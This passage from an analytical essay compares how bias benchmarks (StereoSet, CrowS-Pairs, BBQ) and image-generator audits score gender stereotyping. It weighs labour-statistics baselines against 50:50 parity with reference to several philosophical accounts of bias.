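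The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of items in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite. The ideal is 50. A model that picks at random would also score 50, so Nadeem and colleagues added a language score, *lms*, for how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. They combined the two:

*icat* = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50

Nadeem and colleagues use a scoring rule that gives no credit for leaning against stereotypes. A model with a language score of 90 gets a combined score of 72 whether it prefers stereotypes 60% or 40% of the time. A model that always chooses the stereotype and one that never does both get zero, and the researchers call both fully biased.

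An overall score of 50 can still hide strong preferences, because it averages over the groups and professions in the test. A model that always chose the stereotype for half of them and never for the other half would score 50.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a remark about a surprising discovery by a female or a male astrophysicist. For each sentence, the method hides the words shared by the pair one at a time and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns them given the rest of the sentence. The total excludes names and group words because some are more common than others. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total.

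Here too the ideal is 50%, but no formula penalises a score below it. According to the results table, higher numbers mean more bias, and the lowest score in each row is highlighted, so 40% would count as better than 50%. The problem didn't arise in practice, because all three models leaned toward stereotypes, with overall scores of 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%.

Nangia and colleagues recognised that a percentage does not measure how strong each preference is, so they added a measure of confidence based on the ratio between the two sentence scores. In their view, an unbiased model would score 50% and have confidence values tightly clustered around zero. Of the three models, the most biased by percentage was also the most confident in its choices.

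CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both depend on knowing which sentence is the stereotype. When Nangia and colleagues had annotators check samples from each, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet examples passed. Mislabelled items are scored in the wrong direction, which will tend to pull a biased model's score toward 50 and make it look neutral. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still calls StereoSet a foundational work.

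### BBQ and answers that the text supplies

The ideal score on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is zero, and the sign of the score shows the direction of the errors. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote short scenes about two people and asked a language model questions about them. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, or the reverse.

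To calculate the score, the researchers ignored the "unknown" answers and counted how many of the rest agreed with the stereotype:

*s* = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1

The score *s* is +100% if every such answer fits the stereotype, −100% if every one contradicts it, and 0 if they balance. In disambiguated scenes, the correct answer fits the stereotype exactly half the time, so a model that always answers correctly scores zero. For ambiguous scenes, Parrish and colleagues multiplied *s* by the share of wrong answers, reasoning that biased answers do more harm if they happen more often.

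Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's errors follow stereotypes or oppose them. One model tested on BBQ was equally accurate on ambiguous questions about religion and about nationality, but its wrong answers about religion followed stereotypes much more consistently. Some later work still omits the bias score. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), for example, evaluates methods for reducing bias using only BBQ's two accuracy figures.

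Parrish and colleagues cautioned that a score near zero doesn't prove a model unbiased. BBQ's 58,492 questions come from 325 templates, with about 25 for most categories. It has no category for occupations, so its scores can't show how a model would portray engineers or nurses. It does offer a case where the standard for judging errors is beyond dispute, because the answer is in the text.

### Negative scores in Anthropic's system cards

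Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes BBQ scores in its system cards, which are released with new models and describe their testing. The table lists percentages from four cards published in 2025.

| Model | Bias, disambiguated | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | +0.77 | 79.0 | +1.21 | 98.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −0.98 | 84.0 | +0.89 | 98.8 |
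| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.16 | 86.3 | +0.61 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.60 | 91.1 | +0.21 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.51 | 90.7 | +0.20 | 99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.21 | 82.2 | +0.25 | 99.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.54 | 71.2 | +1.37 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.64 | 88.7 | +0.26 | 99.7 |

Six of the eight models lean slightly against stereotypes when the text gives the answer. All eight lean toward them when it doesn't.

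Anthropic's explanations of the negative scores changed with the scores. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described −0.60 and −1.16 as "minimal skew" and didn't discuss the sign. In August, its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 said any differences from Opus 4 were within the margin of error.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −2.21, by contrast, was seen as a problem. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reported that the model more often avoided stereotypical answers "even when the context confirmed them". It said the model "may have sometimes overcorrected" and that the company was working on the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that performance on this test "wasn't great". In November, Anthropic listed overcorrection "to avoid the appearance of bias" among the things BBQ can reveal.

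Anthropic treated the small negative scores as neutrality or noise and the largest one as a probable fault, and never presented a negative score as an achievement. A rule that rewarded counter-stereotypical errors would rank Sonnet 4.5 first of the eight models on disambiguated questions, but it ranks last when models are ordered by closeness to zero.

Anthropic's interpretation seems right for this test. If a passage says that the girl is struggling with maths and a reader asks who is struggling, "the boy" and "unknown" are both wrong. A request for a picture of an engineer comes with no passage that settles the answer, so "overcorrected" has no clear meaning until someone says what the correct share of women is.

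The imbalance was also small. A score of −2.21 means that, of every 1,000 answers naming a person, about 489 fitted the stereotype and 511 contradicted it. If all the model's wrong answers were "unknown", it was right about 80% of the time when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and 84% of the time when it contradicted it. Most of its errors on these questions would therefore have occurred in either case.

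The ambiguous score also needs to be broken down, because it multiplies the direction of errors by their frequency. Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions and scored +0.25. If Anthropic used the original formula, roughly nine in ten of those errors followed the stereotype; the figure is approximate because the published numbers are rounded. The same model can thus lean in both directions, depending on how much information the question gives.

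A score near zero doesn't mean that a model makes few errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of +0.54 on disambiguated questions is closer to zero than Opus 4.5's −0.64, but Haiku 4.5 answered 29% of those questions wrongly, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. Each score also combines categories such as age, race and gender, so opposite leanings in two categories could cancel out.

In 2026, Anthropic summarised its bias results mainly by comparing new models with earlier ones. In May, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 generally did as well as Opus 4.7, or better, in a group of evaluations that included bias. In June, it described Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to previous models. Such comparisons don't show which way a model is biased.

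### Three numbers instead of one

An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by reporting three averages over the occupations in an audit:

- *R*, the size of stereotype-reinforcing deviations
- *C*, the size of counter-stereotypical deviations
- *O*, the overshoot, or how far the job's former minority gender exceeds 50%

Each job contributes zero to any average that doesn't apply to it. (A job with exactly 50% women has no majority gender and needs separate treatment.) A reader can then reconstruct nearly all of the rules above:

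| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | *R* + *C* |
| Direction credit | *C* − *R* |
| Capped credit | *C* − *R* − *O* |
| Reduction in distance from parity | *C* − *R* − 2*O* |
| Weighted loss | *kR* + *C* |

Only the signed average requires knowing whether each deviation favours women or men. It is worth reporting as a fourth number because it shows a tilt, such as Wikipedia's, that readers of the other three couldn't distinguish from a real effort to break stereotypes.

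Every rule in the table counts *R* as bad, but the rules differ on *C*, which is bad if the aim is to match the workforce and good, at least up to an even split, if the aim is to balance the genders.

Reporting several numbers often leaves no clear winner. Suppose model X has *R* = 5, *C* = 5 and no overshoot, while model Y has *R* = 1, *C* = 20 and *O* = 8. Model X is better by absolute deviation, 10 against 21. Model Y is better under all three credit rules, although its lead shrinks from 19 points to 3 when overshoot counts in full. Under the weighted loss, the order depends on *k*, and model Y is better only if a point of stereotype-reinforcing deviation counts as more than 3.75 times as bad as a counter-stereotypical one.

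A company choosing which version of a model to release needs a single rule, as do researchers who want to track progress on a leaderboard, as Nadeem and colleagues did with StereoSet, so separate figures alone are not enough for them. Publishing several figures also gives a developer more chances to advertise the most flattering one. A developer can reduce that temptation by choosing the rule and any weight before seeing the results, and by publishing the separate figures alongside the ranking.

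## Labour statistics as the benchmark

All these scoring rules start from *b*, the percentage of workers in a job who are women. American audits usually take it from an annual table by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimates it from a monthly survey of households. The table covers people aged 16 or over who have a job in the United States and sorts them into official occupations. It leaves out engineering students, retired engineers and engineers in other countries, any of whom might reasonably appear in a picture of an engineer.

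The estimates are least reliable for small occupations. The 2025 table gives no share of women for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, which include economists, actors, florists and physicists. Figures for occupations just above that size can be erratic. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses 34%, from 2023 data, as the share of judges who are women. The 2025 table gives 50.5%, for a group of 57,000 judges, magistrates and other judicial workers. Judges tend to stay in their posts for many years, so the share can hardly have changed that fast, and much of the difference is probably sampling error or a mismatch between categories. An auditor who used the newer figure would have to move judges from the male-dominated jobs to the evenly split ones.

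Construction figures also vary sharply from year to year. *Numbers Matter* (2026), from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR), shows that women's share of first-line supervisors in construction fell from 6.0% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025, while their share of labourers rose from 3.5% to 4.7%. The 2025 averages cover only 11 months because a government shutdown prevented the October survey. In a fact sheet on pay, IWPR (2026) therefore cautions against strict comparison with other years.

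Some changes in labour statistics reflect real changes in the workforce. *Jobs by gender*, an analysis by the American Institute for Boys and Men, found that men held 87% of life, physical and social science jobs in 1968 and 45% in 2024. A benchmark can move noticeably even within a decade. Twitter's pictures of civil engineers almost exactly matched the workforce in the four-platform study, but would be seven points short of the 2025 figure.

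### How the job category changes the verdict

The official categories often don't correspond to the words people type. There is no category for "babysitter", so *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses the one for childcare workers. A "construction worker" could be anyone in the construction industry, where women hold 11.3% of the jobs, or only someone in a construction trade, where they hold 4.3%. The industry figure includes office staff. Someone who builds websites could fall under web developers (36.8% women) or web and digital interface designers (57.0%).

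The clearest case is "cleaner", for which *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a benchmark of 46% women, an average of two official categories, janitors (29%) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (89%). In the models' images, between 8% and 20% of cleaners were women. That is below all three figures, but the gap ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the model and the category.

The category also determines whether the images reinforce a stereotype. The mostly male images exaggerate the male majority among janitors, but they are counter-stereotypical when compared with maids, who are mostly women. The second comparison would earn them between 69 and 81 points of direction credit. Under the 46% average, cleaning is a male-majority job, although the researchers listed it as historically female.

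"Scientist" has a similar problem. The audit's figure of 48% women covers all life, physical and social science occupations, which range from physicists (about 20% women) to psychologists (about 75%). In the 2025 table, about three in ten people in this group are technicians or research assistants. If people who ask for a scientist have a chemist in mind, the 31.1% for chemists and materials scientists might be a better reference.

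### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Even with these uncertainties, some outputs differ from the workforce by more than any reasonable choice of category could explain. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that people can download and run, on ten historically male and ten historically female jobs. Each version generated 100 images per job from five phrasings, such as "a headshot of a scientist".

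Men appeared in 76.4% of the 8,000 images, and even in 57.6% of those for the historically female jobs. Women made up 1% to 18% of the scientists, depending on the version, which would have been roughly right for 1968, when women held 13% of the jobs in that group.

The researchers scored each version against both the workforce's gender split and an even split. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from their published figures.

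| | Men shown (%) | Average gap from workforce (points) | Distance from parity | Direction credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0 | −27.1 | 28.9 | about +11 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3 | −27.6 | 31.5 | about +10 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0 | −31.2 | 32.5 | about +11 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1 | −20.4 | 29.1 | about +2 |
| US workforce, same 20 jobs | 49.7 | 0 | 31.0 | 0 |

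Whether the newest version improves on the oldest depends on the benchmark. Version 3 Medium is almost seven points closer to the workforce figures than version 1.5, but no closer to an even split. It shows more women in the historically female jobs, where women are the majority, and slightly fewer in the historically male ones.

Measured by distance from parity, versions 1.5 and 3 Medium are also slightly better balanced than the workforce, even though at least 70% of their images show men. As with Wikipedia's librarians, this can happen when men replace women in female-majority jobs. Women are 92% of hair stylists in the workforce and 31% in version XL's images. That 31% is 61 points below the workforce figure but only 19 below an even split. Direction credit even ranks version XL, which shows the most men, far above version 3 Medium, which shows the fewest.

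The researchers recommend comparing images with labour data because this reveals deviations that a 50:50 measure misses. That is true of hair stylists but not of scientists, one of their main examples. Images of scientists with 1% to 18% women are 30 to 47 percentage points from the workforce share and 32 to 49 points from an even split, so they are badly wrong by both benchmarks. The two distances differ by at most |*b* − 50|, where *b* is the percentage of women in the occupation's workforce. This limit is 2 points for scientists and 42 for hair stylists.

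A developer would also often need to change the share of women in the same direction to meet either benchmark. The directions differ only when the model's share lies between the workforce figure and 50%. If 3% of a model's programmers are women, compared with 22% in the workforce, the developer would need to raise the share under both benchmarks. The same is true of nearly all the historically male jobs in this audit, and of the hair stylists in version XL until their share of women reaches 50%.

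In a small extra test of five jobs, the researchers compared Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, using only 20 images per job, so the figures are rough. They describe GPT-image-1 as apparently less biased on four of the five jobs, including firefighter, where 30% of its images showed women, compared with 0% to 6% of Stable Diffusion's. But women are 8% of firefighters, so Stable Diffusion was much closer to the labour benchmark. GPT-image-1 still does better across all five jobs, with an average gap of 12 percentage points from the workforce, compared with 16 to 20 for the Stable Diffusion versions.

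### A benchmark from Finland

An audit can also use another country's statistics. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, selected jobs from Finnish employment data for 2020 and sorted them into five groups by the share of women in each job. In March and April 2024 they asked two image generators, Ideogram and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, for four images of each job. They had 602 images after discarding those with no visible face or the wrong subject. The table gives the percentage of images that showed women.

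| Women in the Finnish workforce | Ideogram | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3 | 46.8 |
| 60–90% | 64.8 | 8.9 |
| 40–60% | 48.4 | 3.2 |
| 10–40% | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Under 10% | 7.6 | 1.8 |

Leppälampi and colleagues concluded that DALL·E 3 overrepresented men in all five groups, but their figures establish this for only four. In the last group, women make up less than 10% of the workforce and 1.8% of DALL·E 3's output, so the output could match the workforce's actual share of women.

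Like Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 would earn a clearly positive score overall under direction credit, although 87% of its images showed men. In the most female jobs, such as speech therapist, 46.8% of the workers it showed were women. This is close to an even split, and direction credit would award it at least 43 points. But DALL·E 3 wasn't balancing its images, since women were only 8.9% of the workers it showed in jobs that are 60% to 90% women. Direction credit would award at least another 51 points for that result, while the two groups of mostly male jobs could subtract at most 48.

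A comparison with the workforce avoids this mistake and shows that Ideogram is the more accurate model, since all five of its shares fall within the Finnish ranges. The researchers described Ideogram's gender representation as fair, which may be too generous because the ranges are wide. If the jobs in the 10–40% group average 15% women, Ideogram's 34.8% is more than twice the real share.

Images that match the workforce's gender shares can also stereotype women and men in other ways. About three-quarters of the women in Ideogram's images were smiling, compared with a third of the men, and 19% of the women showed signs of ageing, compared with 45% of the men. A comparison of employment shares can't detect these differences. The researchers concluded that both models reinforce gender stereotypes.

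### The case for matching the workforce

Labour statistics are attractive partly because other people can check them. An auditor has to name a category and a year, so readers can look up the figure and object to the choice, as they can with "cleaner". Once they agree on the category, they can calculate the gap by subtraction. Developers also can't adjust the official figure to make a product look better.

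A second argument is that accurate pictures support accurate beliefs. Women were 25.9% of American surgeons in 2025. If about a quarter of the surgeons in a set of images are women, a student who knows no surgeons can learn that women do the job and that they are still a minority in it. Both facts might matter to someone choosing a career. If half the surgeons in the images were women, a female student might not expect to be outnumbered.

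This argument works better for image search than for image generators. A page of search results shows dozens of surgeons at once, and a viewer could reasonably take it as a sample of the profession. Someone who asks a generator for one picture sees one surgeon, and a single image can't show a 25.9% share of women. Auditors measure accuracy across a hundred images together, a set that most users never see.

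The third argument is that auditors who use the benchmark don't have to decide how many engineers ought to be women. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives a reason to value this. It argues that calling an algorithm biased in policy and activism makes moral demands on others, such as to correct the algorithm or compensate its victims. It holds that these demands need a public justification, and it objects to imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on people in this way. Measuring bias as a gap from official statistics looks less contentious, since people can agree on how many engineers are women while disagreeing about what the number should be.

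Labour statistics supply only the gender ratio in an occupation. An auditor who calls a difference from that ratio "bias" and expects the developer to remove it is assuming that pictures ought to match the workforce, which is a moral or practical claim. The labour benchmark lets auditors avoid choosing an ideal workforce, but they still have to defend using the actual workforce as the model for pictures.

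### Historical bias

Some researchers reject that claim, arguing that an accurate picture can reproduce past discrimination. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias. It arises when the world as it is, or was, leads a model to produce unwanted results. It can occur even if the data are "perfectly measured and sampled", so more or better data won't remove it.

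As an example, Suresh and Guttag ask whether image search results for "CEO" should reflect the fact that 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women in 2018. They don't propose another number. They think the people affected, among others, should weigh the harms and decide, even if the decision conflicts with accurate data. They add that Google had recently changed its results to show more women.

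The choice of occupational category can determine whether search results counter a stereotype or reinforce it. The Fortune 500 figure covers the heads of 500 very large companies. The official category of chief executives is much broader, and in *Newer Is Not Fairer* it is 31% women. Women made up 10% of the Pew audit's search results, which is twice the Fortune 500 figure but about a third of the official one. The same results therefore counter the stereotype when compared with the Fortune 500 and reinforce it when compared with the official category.

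The objection shows that an accurate picture can do harm, but not that any particular one does. Suresh and Guttag changed their definition of historical bias on this point. In 2019 they wrote of outcomes that are "not wanted", which makes the bias depend on someone's values. Their final version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), refers to "harmful outcomes" instead and replaces the CEO example with word embeddings (numerical representations of words) that link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Under the later definition, a critic of accurate search results needs evidence that the results hurt someone.

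The objection also does not by itself justify a 50:50 split. If discrimination has kept women out of engineering, their share would presumably be higher without it, but nobody knows by how much. It could be 30% or 60%.

### Bias as departure from a norm

A perfectly accurate output can still be biased. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard. Standards can be statistical, moral or legal, among others, and the same output can meet one and violate another. A search that shows 22 women among 100 civil engineers is statistically unbiased if the standard is the American workforce, but morally biased if there is a moral norm against presenting engineering as men's work.

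Danks and London take their main example from the same government table that auditors use. Women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech-language pathologists, so both professions were statistically biased compared with the population as a whole. Auditors would instead treat those percentages as the standard.

They argue that developers should sometimes accept one bias to avoid another. If the present allocation of healthcare is unjust, for example, developers of an algorithm that will help allocate it might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want, making it statistically biased so that it can be morally unbiased. The same defence could apply to image generators that overrepresent women among engineers, provided that the moral standard is sound and the images serve it.

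Direction credit treats a missing woman among engineers and a missing man among nurses as equivalent. In a footnote, Danks and London point out that workplaces have a history of discriminating against women but not against men, so a shortage of women is more likely to be a sign of discrimination. They allow that something unjust may also keep men out of speech-language pathology, but think that establishing this would require a clear moral standard and further facts. If they are right, symmetry alone does not justify giving equal credit for the two kinds of deviation.

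The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a related account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). According to Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Kelly understands bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. "Systematic" excludes random error. If women are 16% of engineers and appear in 12 of 100 images of engineers, the difference could be chance, but a shortage of women across nearly all of 20 jobs and four models could not. "Genuine" means that the norm must really apply, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

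Kelly also distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a neutral one. A coin that lands heads too often is biased only in the neutral sense. On this view, an auditor who finds a gap between pictures and labour statistics has shown at most neutral bias. To criticise the gap as pejorative bias, the auditor must also claim that pictures ought to match the workforce.

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against a separate non-pejorative sense of "biased", while Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use is a misuse. "Deviation" is the safer word for auditors because, if most readers hear "biased" as a criticism, a paper that calls a model "statistically biased" will sound like an accusation even when the only finding is that two percentages differ.

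Some systematic errors also don't seem to be biases. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a hypothetical basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The reviewer argues that this referee is incompetent but not biased. An image generator that moved every job's gender ratio halfway to an even split would be similar. It would be inaccurate for almost every job but would treat male-dominated and female-dominated jobs alike. A generator that tilts toward men resembles a referee who favours one team. Both generators are wrong by the labour benchmark, but only the second seems clearly biased by gender.

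Johnson defends a different theory, in which biases are whatever allows a mind or machine to reach a conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. Human vision, for instance, assumes that light comes from above, and this usually helps. A request for "an engineer" likewise leaves the gender open, and a generator has to draw someone. Any tendency that fills the gap is a bias in Johnson's sense, including one that reproduces the workforce exactly. The theory is neutral about which biases are bad, so it needs a further account to choose between the benchmarks. (Kelly replies that many typical cases of bias don't involve this kind of open question.)

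None of these accounts settles the dispute over benchmarks. Defenders of labour statistics will say that the genuine norm is accuracy, and defenders of equal shares will say that it is equality. Johnson observes that Kelly's theory explains such disagreements well, since each side judges the other by its own norm, but the theory doesn't resolve them. Even the claim that accuracy is a genuine norm is open to doubt. The reviewer of Kelly's book argues that people are required to fit their beliefs to the evidence, which is different from being required to be right. It is even less clear that a norm of accuracy applies to a picture of one engineer, which contains no claim about percentages.

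The accounts do help to narrow the argument by ruling out "biased" as a complete verdict, which Danks and London call "uninformative" unless the speaker names the standard. They also show that counting can establish how far an output is from the workforce, but not whether that distance is objectionable.

Danks and London suggest choosing the relevant standard according to intended use. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased for driving there but biased for driving across the United States. By the same reasoning, someone illustrating a report on the engineering workforce has a good reason to want accurate proportions, while someone designing a careers brochure may have a good reason to show more women. The requests in these audits, such as "a photo of a scientist", don't state a purpose, so auditors can't use intended use to choose between the benchmarks.

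## Equal shares as the benchmark

An auditor who compares pictures with an even split needs no labour statistics, and so avoids disputes over job categories and erratic yearly figures. The auditor also avoids treating the present workforce as the standard for pictures.

An auditor who expects 50% women among civil engineers is still assuming that the profession's present imbalance is either unjust or irrelevant to how people depict it. Applying that figure to every occupation also assumes that the same target suits firefighters, scientists and nurses, whose actual shares of women differ widely. The auditor also sorts everyone into women and men, and gives a missing man among nurses as much weight as a missing woman among engineers.

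A 50:50 benchmark can be defended on two separate grounds: that the gender imbalance among engineers is unjust, or that it is irrelevant to how they should be pictured. The first requires explaining how the imbalance arose and what is wrong with it, while the second only requires explaining what pictures of engineers are for. Most of the philosophical arguments below are about injustice in jobs or in decisions such as hiring, so they need some adapting before they apply to pictures.

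### Trusting the data or assuming that groups are alike

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces disagreements about fair algorithms to beliefs that the available data can't settle. In its running example, a university admissions office wants to choose students for qualities such as grit or potential, but it can't observe these directly, so it relies on grades and test scores.

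People who believe "what you see is what you get" assume that the scores closely reflect underlying ability, so a gap between two groups' scores is a real gap in ability. People who believe "we're all equal" assume instead that the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, so the gap must come from something else, such as a flawed test. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students.

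Giving all groups similar outcomes provably avoids discrimination if the groups have the same underlying ability. If they don't, the same policy discriminates against the more able group, because some of its members get worse decisions than less able people in the other group. Using equal outcomes as the default therefore assumes that the groups are equally able.

The office often can't check which belief is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting who will reoffend. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, the records will exaggerate that group's reoffending. Nobody can measure the true rates, so the model's designer has to assume something about them.

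"We're all equal" also has a weaker reading, which Friedler and colleagues treat as mathematically the same. The groups may differ in ability, but the office should act as if they didn't, because the differences come from things people can't control, such as the quality of a local school. An auditor who chooses 50:50 can likewise believe that equal numbers of women and men would become engineers under fair conditions, or only that pictures should show engineers as if this were true.

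The comparison with test scores is imperfect, because a score measures ability indirectly, whereas a labour survey counts engineers fairly directly. An auditor who prefers 50:50 can accept the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of women engineers, but that count doesn't measure how many women would be engineers if nothing unfair had kept them out.

### When an injustice calls for equal rates

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes measurement bias from "life's bias". Measurement bias makes a group look less able than it is. Life's bias affects the abilities themselves, as when people from poorer families have to take odd jobs and miss the unpaid internships that would have made them better at selling. A shortage of women in engineering would mainly reflect life's bias.

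Not all of life's bias is unjust. If parents in one culture read more bedtime stories to their children, and the children do better as a result, many people would see nothing to correct. Rawls's theory of justice also tolerates some inequalities that luck egalitarians, who object to any disadvantage a person isn't responsible for, would reject. Hertweck and colleagues therefore considered a seemingly natural rule that requires equal rates between groups if and only if the groups have the same potential at birth and either measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias has driven them apart.

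They rejected the rule because of two hypothetical cases. In the first, discrimination has pushed one group into polluted neighbourhoods, where more of its babies develop a terrible disease. A perfectly accurate test identifies the affected pregnancies, and a treatment prevents the disease but causes migraines. That group rightly receives more treatment. Equalising treatment rates would mean treating a healthy child or leaving a sick one untreated, which benefits nobody. The discrimination is unjust, but it gives no reason to equalise the rates.

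The second case leads to the opposite conclusion. Drones rescuing people from a flood save more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, though not because of any injustice, and the city group is ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for moving toward equal chances of rescue, even if that means saving somewhat fewer lives.

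The two cases suggest that knowing whether engineering's gender imbalance is unjust isn't enough to settle whether pictures of engineers should be split 50:50. It also matters who would gain or lose from a different set of pictures.

Statistical parity, the standard that Hertweck and colleagues analyse, is also different from an even split. It requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

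Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply for a job and the company hires a quarter of each group. It hires 5 women and 20 men, which satisfies statistical parity even though only 20% of the hires are women. Equal hiring rates reproduce the gender split of the applicant pool, so they produce a 50:50 split only if half the applicants are women.

The dispute between the two benchmarks can be restated as a dispute over who belongs in the pool for a picture of an engineer. If everyone in the pool has an equal chance of appearing, a pool of working engineers leads to the labour benchmark, while a pool of all adults leads to roughly 50:50. The formula can't determine which pool is right.

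### Unequal outcomes as evidence

The political theorist Anne Phillips offers a way to call an imbalance unjust without tracing its causes job by job. In *Sexual Equality & Socialism* (Dissent, 1997), she argued that, for sex and race, "there is no significant space between equality of opportunities and equality of outcomes". If talents and inclinations are spread roughly equally between women and men, only social structures and conventions can explain why men are concentrated in some jobs and women in others. An unequal outcome is then evidence that opportunities were unequal. According to Stanford University's *Equality of Outcome*, her later paper *Defending equality of outcome* (2004) also argues that people who take equal opportunity seriously should expect equal outcomes by gender.

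An obvious reply is that women choose different work. Phillips accepts that a mother who takes a part-time job may have made a genuine choice, and that everyone chooses within limits. A person without the voice for it, for example, can't choose to be an opera singer. But she objects to limits that apply to everyone born female, whatever their individual talents.

Her argument also gives a reason to care about men in nursing. She traces most inequality in the labour market to the expectation that women will look after children, the sick and the elderly, and she wants men to do an equal share of that work. She was writing about work and home life, not pictures, but pictures of male nurses might help women by weakening the association between women and care, if that association holds them back elsewhere. This doesn't show that a picture of a male nurse matters exactly as much as one of a female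 engineer, so Danks and London's doubt about treating the two alike remains.

### The objection from preferences

Phillips's conclusion depends on the assumption that women and men have similar inclinations. The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards challenges this kind of reasoning in *Only X%*, named after complaints that only x% of senior managers are women. An unequal outcome shows that something differed between the groups beforehand. The difference could be discrimination, but it could also be pregnancy and childcare, or an average difference in interests. Inferring discrimination from the outcome requires ruling out the alternatives.

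Radcliffe Richards also denies that sameness is the natural starting assumption. Women and men differ in obvious physical ways, and she argues that no scientist would presume two such groups are alike on average in every respect not yet studied. She says there is strong and growing evidence of differences in emotions and interests, but does not go into the details.

Surveys of career interests tend to find sizeable average differences, with men more drawn to working with things and women to working with people. But the people surveyed grew up with the existing stereotypes, so the surveys can't show how much of the difference would remain without them. Present job shares are also a poor guide to this, because men's share of American science jobs has roughly halved since 1968, and inborn preferences can't have changed in that time.

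This evidence counts against treating today's workforce as a record of what women and men naturally want. It also gives little reason to expect exactly 50% women in every job under fair conditions. Some jobs might settle at 35% and others at 70%. An auditor who calls every departure from 50% a bias can't allow for this variation, but Phillips can allow for some of it because she assumes only a rough similarity.

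Radcliffe Richards also objects to making equality between the sexes an end in itself. Suppose a society's general principles allow some people to earn more than others. If it then adjusts earnings until women and men earn the same on average, it helps some individuals at the expense of others for a reason not found in those principles. In her view, this breaks the same rule of impartiality that the old laws against women broke.

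Yet she defends something close to what image auditors want. If people underestimate women because they seldom see them in a role, one remedy might be to "flood the relevant areas with women" until the sight becomes familiar. She sees this as an experiment, to be monitored and dropped if it fails or its drawbacks are too great.

This argument is stronger for pictures than for hiring. An employer who prefers women turns away men who would otherwise have been hired, and may get the work done less well. A generated picture of a woman engineer doesn't take anyone's job. But the argument works only if pictures change people's minds, and even then it doesn't favour 50% in particular. The right share would be whatever changes minds, which could be 35% or 60% and could vary between jobs.

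### Qualified candidates and the number 50

Another objection is that parity ignores the supply of qualified people. If a quarter of trained engineers are women, an employer who hires fairly will end up with about a quarter, and it seems wrong to call that biased. Defenders of parity can reply that earlier disadvantages shaped the supply, as with the unpaid internships. That may be true, but using parity as the benchmark makes the employer responsible for what happened before anyone applied.

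The objection has some force for newspapers, which photograph real people, and for search engines, which can only rank existing pictures. It is much weaker for image generators, which can draw any number of women engineers.

The target could also be women's share of the whole workforce, which was 46% in the Pew data, instead of 50%. If women and men with jobs were equally likely to be engineers, 46% of engineers would be women. Every occupation can be 50% women only if the whole workforce is. A defender of 50% can reply that the 46% is partly a result of the unequal division of care, so it shouldn't set the standard. For most American audits the choice hardly matters, since four points is well within the margin of error for 100 images. It would matter more in a country where far fewer women have paid jobs.

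A 50% benchmark can come from giving every category an equal share or from matching the population. The two methods give nearly the same result for women and men, but their results can differ widely for other groups. If an auditor added a category for non-binary people, equal shares would require a third of all engineers to be non-binary, which hardly anyone would propose. Matching the population avoids this problem, so it is the more defensible reason for using 50%.

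### Two audits that count any imbalance as bias

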